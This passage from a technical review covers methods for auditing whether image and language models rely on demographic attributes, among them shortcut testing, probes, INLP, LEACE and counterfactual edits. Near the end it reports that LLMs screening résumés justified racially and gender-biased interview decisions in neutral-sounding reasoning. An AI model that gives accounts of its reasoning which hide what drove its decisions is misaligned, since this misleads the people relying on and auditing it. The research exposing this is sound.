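The strongest case against the heuristic is a skin-disease classifier that Brown and colleagues trained on 12,027 cases from online dermatology clinics. Acne was the most common condition, and patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients. The classifier encoded age strongly. A linear head predicted age with an average error of 9.58 years, compared with 13.29 years for guessing the average age and 7.32 years for a network trained to predict age. The linear head thus achieved 62% of the trained network's improvement over guessing the average.

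The acne model was also unfair, with considerably lower sensitivity to acne in older patients. Separation ranged from 0.058 to 0.076 across the ordinary networks, and at the upper end the odds change by a factor of about two per decade of age. When Brown and colleagues varied how strongly the networks encoded age, the correlation between age error and unfairness was only −0.177, which was not significant (p = 0.075). An auditor would still have found a strong correlation between age and acne, a strong encoding of age, and the kind of failure that a shortcut would produce.

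The networks trained on biased effusion data had an age difference of 11.2 years, smaller than the acne classifier's, and their separation was also lower. Their age error of 9.18 years was about as far along the range between the two reference values as the acne classifier's. By both parts of the heuristic, the acne classifier seems at least as likely to rely on age, but the biased effusion networks had a correlation of −0.668.

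The acne result does not rule out a shortcut. Its correlation is close to the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut for the original effusion data, and the two fall on either side of the usual threshold for significance. Age was probably also harder to hide in the acne task. A correct diagnosis of acne suggests that the patient is young, so a network can't remove all information about age and still recognise acne. The age error also stayed close to its ordinary value over a wide range of gradient settings, which makes a dependence harder to detect. The result does show that any dependence was much weaker than the two measurements would suggest.

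Brown and colleagues list other possible causes of the unfairness. Acne may look different in older patients, with too few examples for the network to learn from. The diagnoses used as labels may be less reliable for some ages, or the photographs may be worse. If one of these is the cause, hiding age would help little, and a developer would do better to collect more pictures of older patients with acne or correct the labels.

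### What the test can and cannot establish

Brown and colleagues count an attribute's effect as a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance, and they let the user decide what is considerable. Shortcut testing therefore does not measure reliance in the sense used so far. The acne classifier may well use age, but the test shows only that its unfairness did not clearly depend on how strongly it encoded age.

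They chose this definition because age can legitimately help with a diagnosis. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, make the same point about skin tone, since melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin. They expect a trade-off between accuracy and fairness when the disease depends on the attribute, but not when the correlation is spurious. On the original effusion data, hiding age made the networks slightly fairer but less accurate, which is consistent with the disease depending on age. For race and cardiomegaly, there was no apparent trade-off.

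The result also depends on the measure of fairness. The logistic regressions detect only steady trends, so separation could be close to zero for a network that performed badly on both the youngest and the oldest patients. For effusion, Brown and colleagues got similar results with three other measures. If some groups are small, any such measure will be noisy and the test may mislead.

Scaling the gradient so that a backbone encodes age less strongly may also remove signs of disease that vary with age, and a network that has become worse for everyone may look fairer. Brown and colleagues excluded effusion networks with an AUROC below 0.8 for this reason, but they call the cut-off arbitrary. Each setting also requires training a new backbone, so the result applies to a way of training and not to one network. The result indicates whether a shortcut is present but not how large its effect is.

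Simulations by Brown and colleagues were somewhat reassuring about the test's error rates. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits as smaller than five or not, and added a coloured square whose colour could be correlated with the correct answer. The test was significant in all 50 runs when the correlation was strong, and in 3 of 50 when it was weak, which is about the number expected by chance.

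### Encoding and fairness across many models

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, seem at first to contradict these results. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, varying the diagnosis, the demographic attribute, the training method and its settings. They then measured how well a linear probe could predict the attribute, and the difference in missed diagnoses between groups. Across the five combinations of diagnosis and attribute they report, the correlation between these two measures ranged from 0.59 (sex, for a collapsed lung) to 0.82 (age, for "no finding"). They conclude that medical imaging AI uses demographic shortcuts.

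The two studies are compatible, because each correlation was calculated across networks trained for the same diagnosis on the same data. Brown and colleagues also found a strong relationship among such networks when the training data were biased, but it disappeared when they compared networks trained on different data. A probe score may therefore help to rank versions of one model, but there is no general score above which a model is likely to be unfair.

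The correlations also don't show that encoding caused the gaps, because Yang and colleagues' networks differed in many training settings that could have affected both encoding and fairness.

Yang and colleagues found that networks that were fair on the original data were often unfair on data from other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, fairness on the original data was negatively correlated with fairness on the other hospitals' data. They then tried several rules for choosing a network using only the original data, and tested the choices in 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and attribute. Choosing the network that encoded the attribute least led to smaller fairness gaps, on average, than choosing the one that was fairest on the original data. As with fresh heads on the blond-hair backbones, the probe was more useful for predicting problems in a new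 setting than for diagnosing the current model.

### Foundation models for X-rays

Developers often reuse a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, as the backbone. In June 2026, Kim, Kim and colleagues tested six such models in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, covering ten X-ray findings and 24 patient attributes, including other illnesses. For each attribute, they subtracted the part of the embedding that a linear regression could predict from that attribute, trained a new linear head, and measured how far the AUROC for the finding fell.

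| Attribute | AUROC of the attribute probe | Average fall in AUROC for findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The models encoded sex most strongly, but removing it made almost no difference. The correlation between attribute and finding predicted the fall much better than probe accuracy did. Across all the combinations, the strength of that correlation explained 50.6% of the variation in the fall. Among the yes-or-no attributes, probe accuracy explained only another 0.6 percentage points.

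But the method itself may produce part of that relationship. In the earlier example, where the embedding contained only the class, 80% of the people with the attribute and 20% of those without it belonged to class 1. If the groups are equally large, subtracting each group's average from its members shrinks the distance between the class averages from 1 to 0.64. Diagnosis would become harder even though the attribute makes no difference within a class. A stronger correlation would make the effect larger. Kim and colleagues accept that their measure shows association and not cause. It also covers only linear use, since a small neural network could still predict sex and race after the subtraction.

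Kim and colleagues also found that a model's use of race was separate from its unfairness across racial groups. The AUROC for findings differed by 0.069 on average between the best and worst of four racial groups. Removing race from the embeddings narrowed this gap only from 0.071 to 0.070 in the six models. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, widened it to 0.079. They think the gap mainly reflects differences in how often findings occur and how they appear in each group, along with chance variation in the smaller groups. These results apply to frozen backbones, and further training of the whole network might change them.

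Encoding has also failed to predict a different harm, the leakage of patients' information. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (November 2026) examined three models and found that, on CheXpert, how strongly a model encoded a patient's age, race or sex had almost no relationship with that patient's vulnerability to leakage (absolute correlations of at most 0.035). The model that encoded demographics most strongly did leak the most overall, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

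A study of synthetic brain scans, cited in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025), also found that networks encoded signals that they did not use for their main task. Achara and colleagues' method compares which image regions matter to three networks: the one under examination, one trained for the same diagnosis on balanced data, and one trained to predict the sensitive attribute. They take it as evidence of a shortcut if the examined network's ranking of regions is more similar to the attribute network's than the balanced network's ranking is. In tests on CelebA, chest X-rays and brain scans, the measure varied with how strongly the attribute correlated with the label in the training data. But the evidence is correlational, because a network can use the same region as the attribute network for a different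 reason.

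## Testing for use by removing or changing the attribute

Shortcut testing requires training many new networks. An auditor with one finished model can instead examine its errors, edit its embeddings or edit its inputs. Examining errors takes the least work because it needs only labelled examples. Editing inputs usually takes the most work but comes closest to the definition of reliance, in which only the attribute changes.

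### Errors where attribute and label disagree

A network that uses gender to predict hair colour should do worst on blond men and non-blond women, for whom gender points to the wrong answer. But these pictures might just be harder. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, therefore compare the model with a "clean" classifier that had no chance to learn the shortcut, because every example in its training data had the same value of the attribute. Their spuriousness score is

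ψ = |1 − A / A(clean)|

where A is accuracy on the examples that go against the correlation. If the model gets 44% of them right and the clean classifier gets 80%, the score is 0.45. On artificial sentences, where Kumar and colleagues could also change the attribute directly, the score had a correlation of 0.83 with the resulting change in the model's predictions.

On CelebA, the auditor should calculate A separately for blond men and non-blond women, the two groups that go against the correlation. Blond men make up only 1.9% of the training pictures in these groups, so a network could misclassify all of them and still score 98% on the two groups together. A clean classifier trained only on women may also do badly on men because it has never seen any, which would make the tested network look less reliant on gender than it is.

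### Erasing the attribute from the embedding

A more direct test erases the attribute from the embedding, passes the result to the unchanged head, and checks whether the predictions change. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a widely used way to do this, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The auditor trains a linear probe with weights w, then removes the part of each embedding x that lies along w:

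x′ = x − w (w · x) / ‖w‖²

The probe's weighted sum is now zero for everyone. Another probe might still find the attribute along a different direction, so the auditor trains a new one on the edited embeddings, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no new probe beats the base rate.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried this method on word vectors that leaned towards "he" or "she". After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two kinds apart fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%, because the method removes only information that a linear probe can use.

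Hiding an attribute may not take many rounds of projection. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, based on the difference between the two groups' averages, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the representation space less.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every group has the same average embedding. The "if" part has a short proof. A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average embedding, and with a convex loss, replacing each output by that average can't raise the expected loss. If all the groups share one average embedding, the replacement is the same for every group, so a constant guess does at least as well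 as any linear predictor.

Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), equalises the averages while changing the embeddings as little as possible. For a yes-or-no attribute, the formula reduces to

x′ = x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where μ is the average embedding, δ is the difference between the two groups' averages and Σ is the covariance matrix. The weights Σ⁻¹δ are those of a linear probe that cancels distracting variation. The fraction is thus an estimate of how much of the attribute an embedding contains, and LEACE subtracts that much of the difference between the groups.

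### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to find out which linguistic properties BERT uses to predict words. They erased one property at a time from the final layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Without any erasure, it was right 94% of the time.

Erasing anything may lower accuracy, so they also removed the same number of random directions. If accuracy fell as much, they concluded there was no evidence that the model used the property. As a further control, they gave the model the erased property as an extra input and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovered, losing that property could explain the drop.

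| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, property erased | Word prediction, random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
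| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes found the starts and ends of phrases far more accurately than the base rate of about 59%, yet erasing this information did not harm word prediction. Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance (p = 0.871). The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in word prediction, computed here from the table, is about −0.09. But with only six properties, a correlation would have to be about 0.89 to be significant, so the phrase-boundary result is better evidence than the lack of correlation.

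The drop to 7.1% is weaker evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations than it seems, because removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors lowered accuracy almost as much. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, as happens in its training, accuracy was 4.7% after either kind of removal. By their own rule, this result is no evidence that BERT used grammatical relations when the word was hidden.

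### What else an erasure removes

If the attribute correlates with the label, erasing the attribute can also erase information about the label. In the invented embedding from earlier, the first coordinate is hair colour, the second is gender, and the two match for 95% of people. INLP's first probe uses the second coordinate, and the projection removes it. But hair colour still predicts gender 95% of the time, so the next probe uses the first coordinate, and removing that leaves nothing. Head A never used gender, but it can no longer classify anyone, so an auditor would wrongly conclude that it had relied on gender.

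LEACE takes only one step, but here that step also subtracts 0.9 times the gender coordinate from the hair coordinate. The table shows the effect on head A and on head B, which relies on gender. The "within class" columns are for a variant described below.

| Person | Head A, original | Head A, LEACE | Head A, within class | Head B, original | Head B, LEACE | Head B, within class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
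| Blond woman | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.06 | 1.32 |
| Blond man | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 1.14 | 1.32 |
| Non-blond woman | −1.0 | −1.9 | −1.0 | 0.2 | −1.14 | −1.32 |
| Non-blond man | −1.0 | −0.1 | −1.0 | −1.4 | −0.06 | −1.32 |

LEACE has made head A's output depend on gender. None of head A's predictions change, because everyone's hair score is exactly 1 or −1. If the scores varied around those values, LEACE would lower a blond woman's score from 0.5 to −0.4, and head A would classify her as not blond.

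In November 2026, He, Li and colleagues, in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable for linear outputs. Suppose an output reflects hair colour and, within each hair colour, has the same average for men and women. Since blond hair is more common among women, the output's overall average must be higher for women. LEACE forces the two overall averages to be equal, so the output must either stop tracking hair colour or start to differ by gender within a class. If it separates blond from non-blond people by the same amount d in both genders, the women's outputs must shift relative to the men's by

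−βd

where β is the share of women who are blond minus the share of men who are. In the example, β is 0.9 and d is 2, which gives the shift of −1.8 between blond men and blond women in the table.

Removing the attribute therefore lowers accuracy more when the attribute is more strongly correlated with the label. Ravfogel and colleagues found this on the Twitter data from Elazar and Goldberg's study by varying the share of positive messages that came from Black writers. After they applied INLP and retrained the final layer, sentiment accuracy fell from 76% to 75% when the share was 50%, and from 84% to 67% when it was 80%.

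Kumar and colleagues prove that even the first probe can pick the wrong direction if it is trained to maximise the margin (the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples), although the attribute's own coordinates would be enough for perfect accuracy. Suppose the first coordinate encodes hair colour and the second encodes gender, with blond women at (1, 0.5), non-blond men at (−1, −0.5), non-blond women at (−1, 3) and blond men at (1, −3). The gender coordinate separates men from women perfectly, but with a margin of only 0.5. A probe with weights (0.78, 0.62) also separates them perfectly, with a margin of 1.09, so margin-maximising training selects it over the gender coordinate. Projecting out that probe's direction mixes gender into the hair coordinate.

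Experiments on clean classifiers confirmed the problem. These classifiers didn't use the attribute, so removing it should not have changed their accuracy. On sentence pairs where the attribute was the presence of negation words, INLP reduced accuracy to chance whenever attribute and label were correlated. On two Twitter tasks, with gender and race as the attributes, it reduced accuracy below 60%. Stopping early didn't solve the problem. In an artificial task where attribute and label agreed 80% of the time, accuracy began to drop after several rounds of removal. By then, changing the attribute moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the first round.

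Amnesic probing would wrongly indicate that all these clean classifiers used the attribute. Removing random directions is a poor safeguard against this error, because a random direction is unlikely to line up with the features the task needs.

### Encodings that a probe misses

Removal can also fail in the opposite way, by missing an attribute that the model uses. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, distinguish a functional encoding, which the model relies on, from a spurious one, which only the probe can use. They gave BERT a task that requires grammatical number, choosing between "goes" and "go" in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies". BERT relied on separate linear encodings of number for nouns and verbs. An auditor who erased the verb encoding from the nouns might see no effect and wrongly conclude that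 BERT doesn't use the noun's number.

This task also shows why a drop in performance doesn't prove that the erased feature was spurious. A model has to know whether the subject is singular to choose the right verb form, so erasing number should hurt performance. Erasing gender also hurt the retrievers discussed earlier on queries that asked about gender.

### A more careful removal test

Kumar and colleagues point out that repeated projection shrinks the embedding towards zero. *Shielded Representations* (2023) partly addresses this with a method that follows the gradients of a neural-network probe without reducing the number of dimensions. But the probe can also learn to infer gender from hair colour, so the method doesn't remove the confound.

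He and colleagues address the confound with Task-Conditional LEACE, which makes the attribute groups' averages equal within each class without changing the difference between classes. In the table above, it leaves head A's output unchanged and reverses head B's predictions for blond men and non-blond women, as a test for use should. They also tested it on chest X-rays in which 88% of the images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. It restored most of the diagnostic performance that a linear classifier had lost with LEACE, and hid the tubes within each diagnosis about as well as LEACE did. They designed the method to protect privacy, so its value for auditing is still mostly untested. Ravfogel and colleagues had earlier used a similar refinement, training each INLP probe on people from a single, randomly chosen class.

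An auditor who runs a removal test should keep the head frozen, since a retrained head is a different model, and should fit the erasure on one set of people and test it on another. On the data used for fitting, LEACE guarantees that a fully trained linear probe will do no better than chance, so a low probe score there is uninformative. On the held-out data, the auditor should include a non-linear probe and report results within each class. After LEACE, He and colleagues could still detect chest tubes within each diagnosis.

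The report should give the number of directions removed and the effect of removing the same number of random directions. It should also count changed predictions in each group, because removing a shortcut that causes errors can raise accuracy. Head B's accuracy rises from 95% to 100% after LEACE because it had been using gender.

Finally, the auditor should repeat the procedure on a clean classifier, as Kumar and colleagues recommend. If the clean classifier's predictions change just as much, the original result is not evidence of reliance.

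### Adding a feature to the input

Some features are easy to add to an input. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of hands after pasting a hospital tag onto every training image of a child who had not reached puberty. To check whether a network relied on the tag, they calculated a spurious score:

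S = P[f(x + c) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j]

Here f(x) is the network's prediction for an image x without the tag, x + c is the same image with the tag, and j is the class that the tag accompanied in training. A score of 0.9 means that adding the tag changes the network's prediction to j for 90% of the images it had assigned to other classes.

Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85 for any of the features they tested, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for all features and classes. They chose these thresholds to get clear-cut cases for testing explanation methods. A model that scored 0.4 would be neither, though the tag would still change many of its predictions. Covering part of an image may itself change the prediction, so an auditor could paste a blank patch of the same size as a control.

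### Screening first, then editing

Text rarely allows such a simple edit, because removing a word may change the correct answer. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) automates the work in stages. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as short code that returns true or false. The method then uses statistical tests to select the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.

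The next stage uses counter-evidence, which consists of examples that have the pattern but not its usual label. In MNLI, for instance, the word "never" tends to occur with the label "contradiction". A classifier that relies on "never" should predict "contradiction" too often for sentence pairs that contain the word but aren't contradictory. *UNMASK* drops any pattern that fails this test, which saves the work of editing text to test it further.

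For the remaining patterns, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the meaning. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks that the meaning is the same. Ravuru and Srivastava then measure the average change in the classifier's probability for the suspected label. They count the pattern as used if removing it lowers that probability significantly and by more than a small minimum.

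Ten patterns from MNLI passed the statistical tests. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six, so the models differed in what they relied on even though they were trained on the same data, with the same correlations. Neither model used the pattern with "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other, although it had one of the strongest correlations. The odds of "contradiction" were about ten times as high when that pattern was present.

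On two sets of film reviews, the method showed that BERT used none of the 13 patterns tested, though this result comes from one model and one random seed. The patterns were sentiment words, and an edit that preserves a review's sentiment presumably leaves other signs of that sentiment. The test therefore shows that BERT didn't depend on those particular words, but it doesn't show that BERT ignored sentiment words in general.

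In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can't hold everything else fixed, and that they often removed several patterns together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each pattern. In a dataset of online comments annotated for eight identity groups, their search found patterns for six but missed two obvious ones, "male" and "female". An auditor concerned about gender would have to add those by hand.

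They also tested LEACE as a remedy. Erasing the confirmed patterns lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by about 15 percentage points. On the online comments, erasure raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 65.4%, although retraining the head on balanced groups reached 71.8%.

### Deleting gendered words from biographies

Sometimes editing the training text is enough. In a simple version of the biography task, a linear classifier uses a small language model's embeddings to predict whether someone is a nurse or a professor. If gender matches profession in every training example, the classifier scores only 63% on test biographies in which the two are unrelated. The same design scores 86.5% when pronouns and gendered titles are deleted from the text. A version that uses an earlier layer scores 93.7% overall and 89.2% in its worst group, about as good as a classifier trained on balanced data. Because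 deleting a few words works so well, success on this task is little evidence that a more elaborate way of removing gender would work elsewhere.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested the full task, which has 28 professions and is harder. They measured how closely a classifier's gender gap in each profession followed the share of women in it. For a classifier based on word vectors, the correlation was 0.896. INLP reduced it to 0.425 but also lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 73.0%. An earlier study they cite deleted names and pronouns and still found a correlation of 0.71, so the remaining text evidently contains other clues to gender. This agrees with Orgad and colleagues' finding that deleting gendered words barely reduced bias.

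### Why gender is hard to change by itself

Photographs have no single element that marks gender the way a pronoun does in text. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) examined four photo collections that researchers use to measure gender bias in models that handle both images and text. In all four, as in Meister and colleagues' experiments, a classifier could predict gender better than chance from the objects or the background alone.

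Hirota and colleagues then checked whether these cues affect the bias scores. One score is the difference between how often a model answers "yes" for men and for women to questions such as "Can this person become a teacher?" They altered the pictures without changing the person's apparent gender, then measured the score again. Covering 10% of the objects changed the score of one model, LLaVA-OneVision, by 20.1% on average. Slightly blurring the backgrounds in one collection changed it by 166%. Changes in lighting, which was only weakly related to gender, had little effect.

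Percentages can exaggerate small changes in a bias score. If a model says "yes" one percentage point more often for men and an edit widens that gap to 2.7 points, the score has changed by 170%. Hirota and colleagues therefore left out the very smallest scores, but the changes were still large enough to alter which models looked least biased. They recommend reporting each bias score with its sensitivity to such edits.

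An image generator could in principle produce a male version of a woman's photograph and keep everything else the same. Hirota and colleagues avoided this because generators introduce biases of their own. A generator trained on similar photographs might also shorten or darken the hair or remove the makeup, so a change in the blond-hair network's prediction would not show that it had responded to gender.

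### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Résumés are easier to edit because an auditor can change the name and leave the qualifications alone. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, using GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, several open models and others to decide whether to interview a candidate. The models showed little bias when given short, simple instructions that warned against discrimination. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men.

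A simple input test can miss reliance that appears in other circumstances. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal this reliance either, because it justified biased decisions in neutral-sounding terms.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of the open models. At each layer, they took the difference between the average activations for two groups, such as Black and White candidates, and divided each coordinate by its standard deviation. They scaled the result to a direction u of length 1 and moved every activation v to the midpoint between the groups along it:

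v′ = v + (b − v · u) u

where b is the position of the midpoint. Setting the position to zero instead, as plain projection does, damaged some models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

The edit reduced the differences in interview rates to less than 2.5% in all cases, and typically to less than 1%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma 2 and Mistral and by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma 3. In settings where the models had not been biased, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%.

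This evidence is stronger than a removal test alone. Changing the names had already shown that race and gender affected the decisions, so the researchers didn't have to infer use from a drop in performance. They also found the directions in a separate set of artificial scenarios that varied the person's race and gender within the same templates, so the directions were less likely to contain information about qualifications, the confound Kumar and colleagues warn about.

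Karvonen and Marks also replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. Some colleges were historically Black, such as Howard and Morehouse, and others were mostly White, such as Georgetown and Emory. The models' decisions again differed between the two groups. A college can signal prestige or location as well as race, so changing the college couldn't show which of these mattered. Editing the race directions greatly reduced the difference, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college and used it.
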